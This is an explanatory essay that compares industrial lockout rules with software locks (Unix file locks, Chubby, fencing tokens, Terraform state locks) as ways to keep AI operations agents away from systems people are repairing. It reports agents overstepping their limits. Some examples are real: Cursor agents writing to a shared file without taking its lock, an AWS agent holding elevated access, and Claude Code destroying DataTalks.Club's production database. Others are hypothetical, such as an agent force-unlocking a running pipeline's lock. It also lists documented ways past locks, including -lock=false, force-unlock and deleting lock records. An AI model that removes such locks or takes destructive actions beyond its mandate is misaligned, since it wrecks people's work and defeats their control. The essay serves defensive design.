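# Software resource locks as lockouts for AI agents: state locks, node cordons, maintenance modes and change freezes

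## What a lockout is, and how to tell whether a software lock is one

Lockout is a safety practice for people who repair machines. Before reaching into a press or climbing inside a mixer, a worker disconnects the machine from its power, padlocks the disconnect switch, and keeps the key until the work is done. In tagout, the weaker variant, the worker hangs a warning tag on the switch and relies on everyone else to leave it alone. Both exist because a machine that is off for repair looks much like one that was left off by mistake, so someone might turn it on.

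Software teams have a similar problem. They have many ways to mark a database, a server or a piece of configuration as "in use, keep off", mostly to avoid colliding with colleagues and scripts. The other party may now be an AI agent with permission to change the same systems. Whether a software lock would keep such an agent out while a person works depends on details that are often not clear from the word "lock". The industrial rule is a useful guide to those details because its drafters had to argue over most of them.

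### The rule for machines

The US rule on lockout is 29 CFR 1910.147, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1989. It covers servicing and maintenance where a machine could start unexpectedly, or release stored energy, and hurt someone. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced the rule, explains the reasons for it. In one accident it describes, a man was changing the paddles inside an asphalt mixer when a colleague, dusting in the control room, knocked a toggle switch. The mixer's door closed on his head and killed him. Accidental activation of this kind was a factor in 29 of the 83 deaths in one OSHA analysis and in 91 of 176 cases in a government survey of injured workers. OSHA also noted that people who find a machine stopped may try to start it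 without knowing that they are putting anyone at risk.

The rule sets a fixed order of steps. The worker finds out what energy the machine uses, shuts it down, isolates it from every energy source, locks each isolating device in the "off" position, and drains or blocks any remaining energy, such as pressure in a hydraulic line. Before starting work, the worker verifies that the machine is isolated, typically by pressing the start button and confirming that the machine does not start.

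OSHA defines an energy-isolating device as a "mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy", such as a manual circuit breaker, a disconnect switch or a line valve. An authorised employee is a person who locks out a machine to service it, and only the authorised employees doing the work may apply the locks. Ordinarily, the employee who applied a lock must remove it, with a supervised exception for when that person is away. When a crew works together, each member puts a personal lock on a shared lockbox or similar device, so the machine stays off until everyone has finished. OSHA explained that "exclusive control" of a lock means only one person can put it on or take it off.

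OSHA insisted that isolation controls a machine's energy and that the padlock only keeps people from undoing the isolation. The padlock therefore doesn't protect workers if the machine has a second power feed that someone forgot to isolate.

### Tags and buttons

The fiercest argument over the 1989 rule was about tags. Many commenters wanted to allow only locks, but other companies had relied on tags for years. One had recorded 130 lost-time accidents in over 488 million working hours between January 1980 and September 1988, and one of those accidents had a marginal connection to tagout. OSHA took such cases seriously and attributed the success of tag programmes to detailed procedures, extensive training, regular reinforcement and, above all, discipline for anyone who violated a tag.

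It still preferred locks because a lock stops a second employee from starting the machine even if that employee does not understand the procedure, while a tag works only on people who see it, read it correctly and obey it. The final rule therefore requires a lock wherever the equipment can take one, unless the employer can show that a tag plus additional measures, such as taking the handle off a valve, gives equal protection. It also requires employers to teach that tags are "essentially warning devices" and may create a false sense of security.

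This carries over to AI agents almost unchanged. A maintenance notice that an agent might read is a tag, and an instruction to respect such notices is roughly equivalent to training. The arrangement may work well for a long time, as it did for the company with the 488 million hours. But it depends on the agent finding the notice, interpreting it correctly and acting on it every time, and it is hard to say what the equivalent of discipline would be. Some software protections depend even more on goodwill. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a guard for coding agents that takes effect only after someone runs a documented, one-line installer. The agents that most need the guard are the least likely to run the installer, because doing so doesn't help with their current task. Meiklejohn compares the result to a door whose lock is lying on a nearby table, with a sign asking people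 to use it.

Under the rule, push buttons, selector switches and other "control circuit type devices" do not count as energy-isolating devices, even when fitted with a lock. J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* (2026), an explanation from a safety-compliance firm, says that a power switch or emergency stop usually interrupts only a control circuit, the wiring that controls whether the machine runs. The main supply is still connected, so a fault or another control can start the machine.

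OSHA does not accept control-circuit devices as lockouts, even when they are well engineered. OSHA (2003) rejected a lockable switch in an emergency-stop circuit, although no single failure in that circuit could defeat the stop or permit a restart. OSHA (2007) also rejected ElectroGuard, a system that let workers lock out electrical, hydraulic and pneumatic power from a remote station. The manufacturer cited three industry standards, but OSHA replied that the system worked through control circuits and so could protect people only during minor servicing, meaning small, routine adjustments during production. OSHA has at least considered relaxing its position, and asked about control-circuit devices and robotics in a request for information, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019). In April 2026 J. J. Keller was still explaining the exclusion to employers as current law.

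### The engineer, the agent and the database

An operations agent is an AI system that changes infrastructure by running commands or by calling APIs, the interfaces that services offer to other programs. It uses credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of who is asking. The service then makes an authorisation check, comparing the request with what that identity has permission to do, and either carries out the request or refuses it. An agent with broad credentials, such as those of a cloud administrator, passes nearly all of these checks, often including those on changing permissions.

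Agents sometimes end up with more access than anyone intended. According to Arctiq's *What has to be in place before an AI agent gets production*, misconfigured access controls and human error gave an AI agent elevated access at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and contributed to a 13-hour disruption. Arctiq is a vendor writing about a customer problem, so its account deserves some caution, but mistakes of this kind are common.

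Suppose an engineer is repairing corrupt order records in a shop's production database (the live one that customers depend on). The engineer has stopped the shop's application from writing to the database and is correcting tables by hand, one command at a time, with a restart or two along the way. An operations agent with administrator credentials is still running, and its job is to keep services healthy. Twenty minutes into the repair, it receives an alert that the database is not accepting orders. The usual remedies are to restart the database, reapply its standard configuration or restore last night's backup, and any of them could wreck the half-finished repair. The agent could do this without bad intent, like the worker who comes across a stopped machine and reaches for the switch.

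The engineer could lock a tool. If the team changes the database through a deployment system with a "pause" setting, for example, the engineer could pause that system. This resembles locking the start button. The agent cannot deploy, but it can still log in to the database directly or ask the cloud provider to restart the server. *AI Can't Touch This*, a short blog post on jedi.be, describes a similar lock on a smaller scale. Coding tools such as Bolt.new let users mark files that the built-in AI may not rewrite. If only the coding tool enforces the mark, it does not stop another program with access to the same files.

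Alternatively, the engineer could set the database to refuse requests from the agent's account. The authorisation check then blocks those requests whether they come from a command line, a script or a graphical console. This is much closer to isolating the supply. Read literally, OSHA's definition would exclude every software lock, since none is a mechanical device. But the principle of placing the block at the isolation point, where all requests have to pass, still applies to software.

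A database often has more than one point where an action can be blocked. Its own authorisation check covers people and programs that log in to it. A request to delete the server it runs on goes to the cloud provider, whose separate check may not take account of a refusal by the database. The machine rule addresses the same problem in equipment that runs on both electricity and compressed air by requiring a lock on each isolating device.

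### Five questions to ask of any lock

The industrial rule suggests five questions, and the engineer could put them to any of the locks on offer before starting the repair.

1. Where is the refusal enforced? If each tool has to look for the lock and decide to honour it, the lock is advisory and the engineer has hung a tag. A mandatory lock is one that the system guarding the resource enforces on every request, whether or not the requester checked for it.

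2. Who can release the lock? The holder, meaning the person or process that placed the lock and is working under it, should be the only one who can in ordinary use. A lock tied in this way to one identity is a personal lock. It is important to ask who *can* release it as well as who is supposed to. A policy may reserve release to the engineer while the system accepts the same command from any administrator, and in the running example the agent is an administrator.

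3. Which routes to the resource does it miss? One open valve is enough to defeat a lockout. For the database, the engineer would want to go through direct logins, the cloud provider's API, the platform that runs the database process, the deployment system and any scheduled jobs. Some routes also run through a different identity. If the agent changes a configuration file and the deployment system applies the change under its own account, a refusal aimed at the agent's account will not catch it.

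4. Can it lapse, or can something clear it, without anyone deciding? Padlocks have no timer. Software locks may expire after a set period, vanish when a server restarts, or fall to an automated process that keeps returning a system to its declared configuration. Expiry does have a purpose, as it disposes of stale locks, the ones that outlive a holder who has crashed, finished or gone away. The machine rule handles that problem with procedures, including an orderly handover between shifts, and it leaves the release to a person.

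5. Does it name its holder, and can the holder test it? OSHA required a name on every lock partly because a forgotten lock then leads to its owner, and if nobody can find the owner, that person may still be inside the machine. A strong block and a name can come from separate things. OSHA accepted a steel plate bolted across a pipe as a lockout device, but because the plate carried no name it wanted a tag on it as well. Testing corresponds to pressing the start button. The engineer would have to try a harmless change with the agent's permissions, since a test under the engineer's own account would show nothing about what the agent can do. A refused test also clears only the route that it used.

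### Where the comparison is weak

A machine has a limited number of energy supplies, and a worker can walk round and find them. Requests to a database can come from anywhere on the network, and anyone who issues a credential or connects another tool adds a new route. An engineer's list of routes is therefore more likely to be incomplete than the worker's list of energy supplies, and it may go out of date during the repair.

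Identity is also less clear in software. One person holds the key to a padlock, but several people and programs may share an administrator account, and an agent may run under the account of the person who started it. If the engineer and the agent log in as the same user, the database cannot refuse one and serve the other, so a personal lock is impossible until they have separate identities.

The engineer usually needs the database running, too. No one can run a padlocked machine, not even the person repairing it. When a test needs power, the rule requires workers to clear the area, remove the locks, run the test, and then isolate and lock the machine again. That procedure would be unworkable for a database repair. The engineer needs a lock that blocks the agent's commands but allows the holder's, which is harder to build than an open circuit breaker.

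Removing a padlock without the key takes bolt cutters, but an agent may be able to clear a software lock with a single command, the same one the holder would use. In the agent's logs, this could look like routine housekeeping. Software locks therefore depend much more on permissions to make unauthorized removal difficult.

Finally, the harm is usually to data and service, and less often to people. A team can sometimes restore lost records from a backup, so it may reasonably accept a weaker lock for a small job, much as OSHA accepts control circuits for minor servicing. Keeping everyone out can also leave customers waiting. OSHA's machine rule makes a comparable allowance for welding on pressurised pipelines when continuity of service is essential and a shutdown is impractical, but only with documented procedures and special equipment. Some hospitals and power grids depend on databases, though,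 and for those databases the factory standard seems about right.

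## Why most software locks depend on cooperation

Programmers mostly use locks to keep well-behaved programs from interfering with each other. *Mandatory File Locking For The Linux Operating System* (Walker, 1996) gives a user's mailbox file on a Unix machine as the most common case. Suppose the mail reader is deleting a message while the delivery program adds one. Each reads the file, changes its own copy and writes it back, so the second write erases the other program's change. If both programs take a lock before reading and release it after writing, they go one at a time and neither change is lost.

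Such a lock only needs to signal when a cooperating program should wait, not stop a program that ignores it. Most locks in use today come from this tradition.

How much that matters depends on the job. In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) distinguishes locks for efficiency from locks for correctness. When an efficiency lock fails, two machines do the same work, and a customer might get the same email twice. Failure of a correctness lock can lead to lost data or a patient receiving the wrong dose of a drug. The engineer repairing the shop's database needs a correctness lock.

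### Advisory and mandatory locks on files

Unix has two main calls for locking a file, flock and fcntl, and both normally place advisory locks. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks for conflicts when a program requests a lock, but not when a program reads or writes. According to the Linux manual's *flock(2)* page, a process with suitable permissions "is free to ignore the use of flock()" and write to the file. The manual's *fcntl_locking(2)* page describes advisory locks as "useful only between cooperating processes". Even programs that check for locks can miss each other's if they use different calls, because Linux keeps flock and fcntl locks separate on local files.

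Databases have advisory locks too. In PostgreSQL, an application can lock a number and define what that number means. The engineer could choose a number to mean "repair in progress", and the lock would appear in the server's list of current locks. But nothing connects that number to the order tables, so the agent's commands would still go through. The lock would also disappear when the engineer's session ended, so it would be gone after the first restart. PostgreSQL does enforce its ordinary locks on rows and tables, and a transaction that needs a locked row waits for it. But transactions are supposed to be short, and a repair that includes restarts can't fit inside one.

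The designers of System V, an early commercial version of Unix, tried to enforce locks on files. Walker explains that not all programs honoured advisory locks because there was "a lot of poorly written code out there". The System V scheme applied only to files that someone had marked with an otherwise meaningless combination of permission settings. Programs took locks in the usual way, but the kernel checked every read and write of a marked file against those locks. A conflicting request either waited or failed.

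Linux adopted the scheme, but it never worked reliably. The kernel checked for a lock only at the start of a write, so another program could obtain the lock just after the check and the data could still change while it held the lock. Enforcement was also dangerous. Walker warned that "Not even root can override a mandatory lock" (root is the all-powerful administrator account), so a runaway program could do great damage by locking a crucial file. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a request to read a locked file could also freeze a file server.

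Walker then explains that root, which could not override a mandatory lock directly, could change the file's permissions so that the kernel treated its locks as advisory. An agent with broad credentials is in much the same position with many modern locks, because it has permission to change the setting that makes the system enforce them.

Kernel developers made mandatory locking optional in 2015, and several Linux distributions soon switched it off. In the patch *fs: remove mandatory file locking support*, Layton (2021) reported hearing of one problem since then. Someone had moved to a newer distribution with a configuration file that still included the setting for mandatory locking, and the machine failed to start properly. That person wasn't using mandatory locks and deleted the setting. Linux dropped support for mandatory locks in version 5.15.

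Linux dropped mandatory locking because its implementation was unreliable and almost nobody used it. Those reasons don't mean that enforcement cannot work, and SMB, a protocol for sharing files over a network, still has mandatory locking. Since Linux 5.5, a program that calls flock on a file on an SMB share gets a mandatory lock, and reads and writes through any other open handle to the file fail. The program makes the same call as it would for a local file, and only the system guarding the file is different.

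### Why Google chose advisory locks

Chubby is a lock service that Google built for its own systems, mainly so that groups of servers could agree on which of them was in charge. A program might hold a Chubby lock for hours or days, which is closer to the length of a repair than to the split second a mailbox lock lasts. Chubby's locks are still advisory, and *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) explains why Google rejected mandatory ones.

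Chubby locks often protected something in another service, such as data on a file server. Enforcing the locks properly would have required more extensive changes to all those services. This extra work is an obstacle for any lock that is in a different system from the thing it protects.

Operators also needed to reach locked files for debugging and administration, and Burrows did not want to force them to shut down applications first. Administrative software on a personal computer can tell the user to close everything or reboot, but that is harder in a large system with many users. The argument is sensible when a program holds the lock and a person with administrative access has to get past it. In the database repair, however, the person holds the lock and the agent has the administrative access, so an exception meant for Google's operators would let the agent through.

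Burrows's last reason was that mandatory checks would add little. Google's developers already wrote checks into their programs to confirm that they held the right lock, and a buggy or malicious program had many chances to corrupt data when nobody held a lock. This argument seems fair for a service that runs all year, but it is weaker for a repair, because the tables are half-corrected only while the engineer is working and protection for that hour would be well worth having.

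Chubby excluded people through access control lists, which were separate from its locks. Each file had lists naming who could read it, who could write to it and who could change the lists. A client needed write permission to take a lock, so that someone with only read access could not hold up a writer. The locks then helped the people and programs that had permission avoid interfering with each other. An agent with administrator credentials already has permission, so the lists would not exclude it.

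AI agents also may not check locks as diligently as Google's developers did. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran many coding agents in parallel and had them claim tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock for too long or never released it. According to d3dev's second-hand summary of the experiment, agents also sometimes wrote to the file without taking the lock. Anthropic used a simpler arrangement in which each agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder. This is reasonable for dividing up work, where a failure mostly means that two agents solve the same problem, but it would be a poor way to protect a production database.

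### Leases and fencing tokens

A stale lock can keep everyone else waiting forever. The usual remedy is a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. Chubby extends leases by 12 seconds at a time by default, and its client software renews them in the background. Some Kubernetes maintenance tools use leases too. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed the Redlock locking algorithm and blogs as antirez (2016), considers a distributed lock without automatic release "basically useless".

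Expiry creates a new problem, which Kleppmann illustrates with two programs updating one file in shared storage. Client 1 takes the lease, reads the file and then pauses. Language runtimes sometimes halt a program to free memory, in bad cases for several minutes. During the pause, the lease expires, and client 2 takes it and writes a new version of the file. Client 1 then resumes without detecting the expiry and overwrites client 2's work with its outdated version. The file is corrupted even though both clients followed the rules. The database HBase once had this bug.

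Client 1 can't fix this by checking the clock before it writes, because the pause may fall between the check and the write. Avoiding pauses isn't enough either, since the network may delay the request. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that the lock service issues with each lease and that is always higher than the last. The client attaches its token to every request. The storage keeps a record of the highest token it has received and refuses anything lower. Here is the same sequence with tokens, assuming that the previous holder had number 32:

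| Event | Highest token the storage has received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 takes the lease with token 33, then pauses | 32 | No write yet |
| The lease expires and client 2 takes it with token 34 | 32 | No write yet |
| Client 2 writes with token 34 | 34 | Accepted |
| Client 1 resumes and writes with token 33 | 34 | Refused, because 33 is lower than 34 |

The second row shows that the storage can reject an old token only after it has received a newer one. The lock service has already replaced client 1, but the storage has no record of that. If client 1 resumed now, the storage would accept its write, because 33 would still be the highest token it had received. If client 2 had already read the old file, it would then overwrite client 1's change. Kleppmann therefore recommends sending a token with every access made under the lock. If client 2's first read carries token 34, the storage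 will refuse token 33 from then on.

Burrows had described the same technique ten years earlier. A Chubby client could send the file server a count of how many times the lock had changed hands, and the server needed one extra "if" statement to reject an old count. For servers that could not make this check, Chubby had a delay that Burrows called imperfect. It could wait up to a minute before reissuing a lock whose holder had failed, so that late requests had time to arrive.

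Kleppmann criticised Redlock for not producing fencing tokens, and Sanfilippo objected to fencing in his reply. He argued that locks are most useful where there is no other control over the shared resource, as when a program calls an outside service or moves a physical object. He also questioned why anyone needs a strong lock if the storage can already reject conflicting writes. As an alternative, he proposed that a client mark the resource with a random value and write only if that value is still there. Kleppmann conceded that the reply made some good points but stood by his conclusions.

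Sanfilippo is right that many resources cannot check a token, but a lock on such a resource makes a poor lockout because nothing there will stop a party that goes ahead anyway. His random value also works only if something compares it with the resource's current state at the moment of writing. With either method, a lock is enforced only if the resource itself checks it. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, a vendor's account of building a lock with fencing tokens, similarly concludes that all of a system's components "must participate in the protocol".

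Fencing alone would not protect the engineer either. If the database also accepts commands with no token, the agent can keep sending them. If the database only compares token numbers, a client could make up token 35. Chubby guarded better against made-up tokens, since a server could check with Chubby whether a token was still valid.

The engineer's work can also be lost when everyone follows the rules. Suppose the engineer holds token 33 on a ten-minute lease and takes a long phone call. The lease runs out, and the agent properly obtains token 34 and starts restoring last night's backup. When the engineer comes back, the database refuses the engineer's commands because only the newest token holder can write. Fencing has worked as designed, but the repair is gone. A lockout should make the agent wait until a person decides that the engineer has finished.

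### When two parties look like one holder

A lock must also be tied to a holder, which is often not a person. The fcntl locks on Linux belong to a process (one running program), so the program's threads share them and cannot use them to keep each other out. If any part of the program opens the locked file and closes it again, the kernel releases all of the program's locks on that file. The Linux manual warns that a library function can do this without the programmer realising. With flock, the lock belongs to a particular opening of the file. A program can pass that opening to another program it starts, and either one can then release the lock.

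PostgreSQL ties its session-level advisory locks to a session, which is one connection to the server. A session that already holds a lock can always acquire it again, even if other sessions are waiting for it. This is convenient when one program requests a lock twice, but if an engineer holds the lock and an agent sends commands through the same connection, the agent's request will also succeed, and it will appear that no one else is using the database.

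Other locks check a value. For simple cases, Kleppmann recommends storing a value with the lock and deleting the lock only when the caller supplies the same value, so that a late client doesn't accidentally release a lock that now belongs to someone else. But the value doesn't identify the caller, and anyone who can read it can supply it. Terraform's lock ID is such a value.

In each case the system compares what the requester presents with what it recorded when it granted the lock. If two parties present the same process, session, account or value, the system treats them as the same holder, and lock ownership does not protect either from the other. Stricter enforcement would therefore not help an engineer who shares a login with the agent.

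## Terraform and OpenTofu state locks

Terraform is a tool for infrastructure as code. A team writes text files describing the servers, networks and databases it wants, and Terraform calls the cloud provider's API to create them. Its plan command lists the changes it would make, apply makes them, and destroy deletes everything Terraform has on record. OpenTofu is an open-source fork of Terraform with nearly the same commands and locks.

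Terraform keeps its record in a state file. If the text files define a database called "orders", the state file identifies which of the provider's databases that is. Without the state file, Terraform would treat "orders" as missing and try to create it. It could also delete a database the team still needs if it used the wrong state file.

Terraform locks its state, which is its record of the infrastructure, because two runs that save the state at the same time can damage it. According to *State Locking*, a page in HashiCorp's Terraform documentation, Terraform takes the lock for every operation that could write to the state and stops if it can't get it. The lock doesn't protect the infrastructure itself, because neither the cloud provider nor the database checks the lock before carrying out a command.

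### One apply on Amazon S3

Terraform can keep its state in several kinds of storage, called backends. A common choice is Amazon S3, which stores files as named objects. According to HashiCorp's page on the S3 backend, locking is off by default, and a team turns it on with the `use_lockfile` setting.

HashiCorp's source code for the S3 backend shows how Terraform takes a lock when a deployment pipeline runs an apply with S3 locking turned on. Terraform generates a random ID and puts it in a small record with details of the run. It uploads this record next to the state file, under the same name with ".tflock" added, and tells S3 to refuse the upload if an object with that name already exists. If two runs try at the same moment, S3 accepts only one record, and only the run that uploaded it gets the lock.

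Terraform then reads the state, makes the changes and uploads the new state. At the end it downloads the lock record, checks that the ID matches its own and deletes the record.

A second run that starts in the meantime fails at the upload. Terraform then fetches the existing lock record and prints it to show the user what is blocking the run. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Workflow to Unlock Development Cluster Terraform State* reproduces one of these error messages, from June 2026. It lists the lock's ID, the state file's path, the operation (an apply), the Terraform version and the creation time. The "Who" field identifies the holder as runner@runnervm3jyl0.

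That name looks like an account on a temporary build machine, so it identifies a pipeline job, not a person. Terraform fills in the field itself, with what HashiCorp's code describes as "user@hostname when available", and S3 does not verify it. An agent running under an engineer's account on the engineer's laptop would appear as the engineer. AWS's *Backend best practices* recommends also keeping CloudTrail logs, which record the AWS identity behind each request to the storage. These logs are better evidence of who removed a lock, provided the agent and the engineer have separate AWS identities.

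The S3 lock is advisory because neither S3 nor Terraform's code for uploading state checks it before new state is written. S3 refuses a second lock record no matter which program sends it, but it accepts new state from anyone with permission to write it, whether or not they hold the lock.

Terraform's S3 state lock sounds stronger than it is because its name resembles that of S3 Object Lock, a separate feature that can prevent anyone from deleting a version of a file for a set period. *OpenTofu/Terraform state locking with S3 object locking* (2025), a personal blog post, includes turning on Object Lock in its instructions for setting up Terraform's lock, but Terraform doesn't use that feature. The .tflock record is an ordinary object that anyone with delete permission can remove.

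Terraform also numbers each version of the state with a serial. *Terraform state schema*, a discussion on HashiCorp's forum, explains how this catches an outdated plan. If two people each save a plan and the first applies theirs, the serial goes up, and Terraform rejects the second plan because the serial has changed. This resembles a fencing token, but Terraform compares the serials before it starts work. S3 doesn't compare them when a run saves its state at the end, so a run that was up to date when it started can still overwrite someone else's newer version.

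### Older locks, OpenTofu and no lock at all

Before Terraform 1.10, teams that kept state on S3 put the lock in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. This works much like the S3 lock, since DynamoDB accepts the lock record only if no record with that key exists. HashiCorp has deprecated the DynamoDB method and plans to remove it in a future minor version. OpenTofu has kept both methods. According to its *Backend Type*, the project prefers the S3 lock but has no plans to deprecate either.

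A team moving from DynamoDB locks to S3 locks can use both during the move, and each run must then obtain both. OpenTofu warns against switching in a single step if people run the tool from several machines. A machine with the old configuration may take a lock in DynamoDB while another takes one in S3, and both runs can then write to the same state.

Some backends don't support locking. On S3 with no lock configured, Terraform's locking function returns without an error and the run continues. Terraform normally prints nothing when locking works, so the output usually doesn't show whether a run held a lock. To find out, an engineer has to check the configuration or start a second run to see whether Terraform refuses it.

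### Documented ways past the lock

The simplest way to bypass the lock is the `-lock=false` flag, which makes Terraform skip locking for a single command. Most commands accept the flag, though HashiCorp advises against using it. Because Terraform doesn't access the lock record, the user doesn't need any permission on it.

Some teams have used the flag routinely. In *Failed to save state during terraform apply -lock=false*, another discussion on HashiCorp's forum, a user had disabled locking in an automated pipeline because jobs occasionally failed and left locks behind. The run then could not save its state to HashiCorp's hosted service, apparently because the service, unlike S3, required a lock first.

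The second way is the force-unlock command, which takes a lock ID and removes the lock. HashiCorp's *terraform force-unlock command* describes an option that skips the confirmation prompt, so a script or an agent can run the command unattended. HashiCorp says people should use the command only on their own lock, after automatic unlocking has failed, but Terraform does not enforce this.

Someone can also delete the lock record directly in storage without Terraform or the lock ID, and this can be ordinary maintenance. The Ministry of Justice's *Delete terraform state lock* gives the ministry's engineers a short script for deleting the record from DynamoDB and steps for doing it by hand in the AWS console. It says that repeated failures to get a lock probably mean an earlier run left the record behind by mistake. That is a sensible guess in a pipeline where jobs crash, but the instructions don't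 include a step to confirm that the earlier run has ended.

Terraform's locks have no expiry time, so each lock record stays until someone deletes it, and stale locks build up. This is an advantage for a lockout, since the lock can't expire during a long phone call. But people who often have to clear stale locks get used to clearing them, and an agent that learns from a team's runbooks could pick up the same habit.

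An agent looking for its next step may not even need the runbook, because the error message itself can show how to get past the lock. *Terraform acquires a state lock to protect the state from being written*, a post on the forum of the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes a complete refusal message. The message starts with the lock's details, including the ID that force-unlock needs, followed by the reason for the lock and a request that the user resolve the problem. The last sentence gives the -lock=false flag, which avoids the lock altogether, with a warning that this is not recommended.

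The same advice appears when nobody is holding a lock. HashiCorp's support site describes a locking error caused by a leftover state file on the user's own machine. A person or an agent that has seen a few of these errors may reasonably start to treat the message as a technical fault.

### What the lock ID protects

HashiCorp says that force-unlock requires an ID "to protect you", and it does, in a narrow set of cases. Suppose a crashed job has left a lock with ID A, and an engineer copies the ID to clear it. Before the engineer runs the command, a colleague clears the lock and starts a new run, which takes a lock with ID B. The engineer's command still contains A, which doesn't match B, so Terraform refuses to remove the colleague's lock.

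This check can still fail because Terraform reads the record, compares the IDs and deletes the record in separate steps. If someone else acquires the lock in the short time between the comparison and the deletion, Terraform will delete the new holder's lock. A comment in HashiCorp's code for the DynamoDB lock proposes deleting the record only if the ID still matches at the time of deletion.

Terraform shows the lock ID to anyone the lock blocks, and it doesn't check whether the person running `force-unlock` is the one named in the lock record. Requiring the ID therefore guards against removing the wrong lock by mistake, but it can't stop a person or agent from removing a lock they have no authority to remove.

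In the usual setup, storage permissions do little to stop an agent from removing someone else's lock. HashiCorp says an identity needs permission to read, write and delete the lock record to use the S3 lock. It needs the delete permission because each run deletes its own record when it finishes. But S3 grants that permission on the object's name, regardless of who created the object, so an identity that can remove its own lock can remove anyone else's. An agent that can run Terraform normally can therefore do this without administrator credentials, unless the team adds a storage policy that denies it access during the repair.

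AWS recommends an alert whenever someone unlocks state from a developer's workstation, because most changes should go through a pipeline. With the alert, the engineer might learn quickly that a lock has been removed, but only after the fact, and an agent running inside the pipeline wouldn't trigger it.

### Two writers

Forcing a lock is harmless if the process holding it has crashed, but causes trouble if that process is only slow. In the following example, a pipeline is taking 20 minutes to create a second copy of a database, and an agent is trying to add a firewall rule. The state's serial number starts at 41.

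| Time | What happens | State in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The pipeline takes lock A, reads the state and starts creating the database copy | 41 |
| 14:12 | The agent starts an apply, and Terraform refuses it and prints lock A | 41 |
| 14:13 | The agent forces lock A open, runs apply again, takes lock B and reads the state | 41 |
| 14:14 | The agent creates the firewall rule, saves its state and releases lock B | 42, with the firewall rule but no database copy |
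| 14:20 | The pipeline finishes the database copy and saves its state | 42, with the database copy but no firewall rule |

Both runs started from serial 41, so both saved a version with serial 42, and the pipeline's version replaced the agent's. The firewall rule still exists at the cloud provider, but Terraform no longer has a record of it. The next plan will propose creating it again, which may produce a duplicate or an error, and a later destroy would leave the rule behind. The pipeline reports a problem only after it has saved the damaged state, when it tries to release lock A and can't find the lock's record.

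The agent's mistake at 14:13 would be easy to make because the lock record shows when the run started but not whether it is still going. A 12-minute-old lock looks the same whether the run crashed after one minute or is about to finish.

Javed's *How we recovered tfstate after force-unlock raced a CI apply* describes a similar incident in a staging environment (a copy of a system for testing). An engineer saw an unfamiliar lock ID, assumed that a crashed pipeline job had left it, and force-unlocked the state. The job was still running, slowly, because it had about 600 resources to check. Storage recorded three versions of the state within 84 seconds, and the next plan proposed destroying and recreating 38 healthy resources. Javed's team spent 2 hours and 40 minutes restoring the last good version of the state from S3 and then adding back, one at a time, six resources that the engineer had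 actually changed.

The account has several problems. Javed's firm sells this kind of recovery work. The engineer asks for help at 4:48 pm, but the log records the forced unlock at 16:50:18, which makes sense only if the two clocks were in different time zones. The title describes the pipeline job as an apply, while the text describes a scheduled plan, and an ordinary plan doesn't save the state. Javed also refers to an expiry time on the lock, which Terraform doesn't set. The script the team later adopted to check a lock's age looks up the wrong record, which holds a checksum of the state.

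The incident may still have happened. The reported sequence is possible, and HashiCorp warns that force-unlocking state while someone else holds the lock could lead to multiple writers. But the times and numbers are too unreliable to show how often this occurs or how much damage it does.

Backups of the state are useful in any case. HashiCorp and AWS both recommend versioning on the S3 storage, which keeps earlier copies of the state. In the firewall example, the team could compare the agent's copy of state 42 with the pipeline's to see what the pipeline's was missing.

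### The DataTalks.Club loss

The best-known case of an AI agent doing damage through Terraform involved no lock, as far as the published accounts show. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data and machine-learning engineering. In February 2026, he was supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it destroyed the production system behind the courses. He wasn't a beginner; he covers Terraform in his teaching, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an introduction to an interview with him.

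Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he wanted to move another website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

Grigorev began at about 10 pm on 26 February on a new computer, but the state file was still on the old one. When Claude ran plan and then apply, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started creating it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked Claude to identify and delete only those.

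While Claude worked on this, Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder, which contained the old state file, to the new computer and pointed Claude to it so that it could compare the duplicates with the originals. Grigorev did not notice when Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state with the old one, which listed the real production system. Claude then said it would run `destroy`, since deleting the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev because he believed the state listed only the duplicates, and he let Claude go ahead.

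At about 11 pm, the command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Its automatic snapshots disappeared with it. AWS support found a snapshot that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion.

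*Thinking of using AI with Terraform?* (Agunbiade, 2026) traces the loss to the replacement of the state file. This fits Grigorev's account better than the explanation in Fortune (2026), which blamed a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That earlier mistake created the duplicates, but it couldn't have deleted production, because Terraform had no record of production at that point. Agunbiade works for Gruntwork, which sells Terraform tools, and recommends keeping state in shared storage with locking, among other measures.

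Shared storage would probably have prevented the accident, because the new computer would have read the correct state from the beginning and there would have been no duplicates to clean up. Locking would not have helped, since nobody else was running Terraform. Claude's destroy command could have taken the lock, deleted everything and released the lock as normal.

Terraform locks a state file even when the file is on a local disk. Terraform writes a small lock file beside the state while a command is running, according to a guide from env0, another company that sells Terraform tools. But Claude replaced the state between commands, when there was no reason for a lock to exist.

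If a colleague had been halfway through an apply on the old computer, the lock would not have protected the database either. A state lock covers only one copy of the state, and Claude was working on another machine from a second copy with its own lock. Both copies described the same database, so an agent could destroy it using one copy while someone held the lock on the other.

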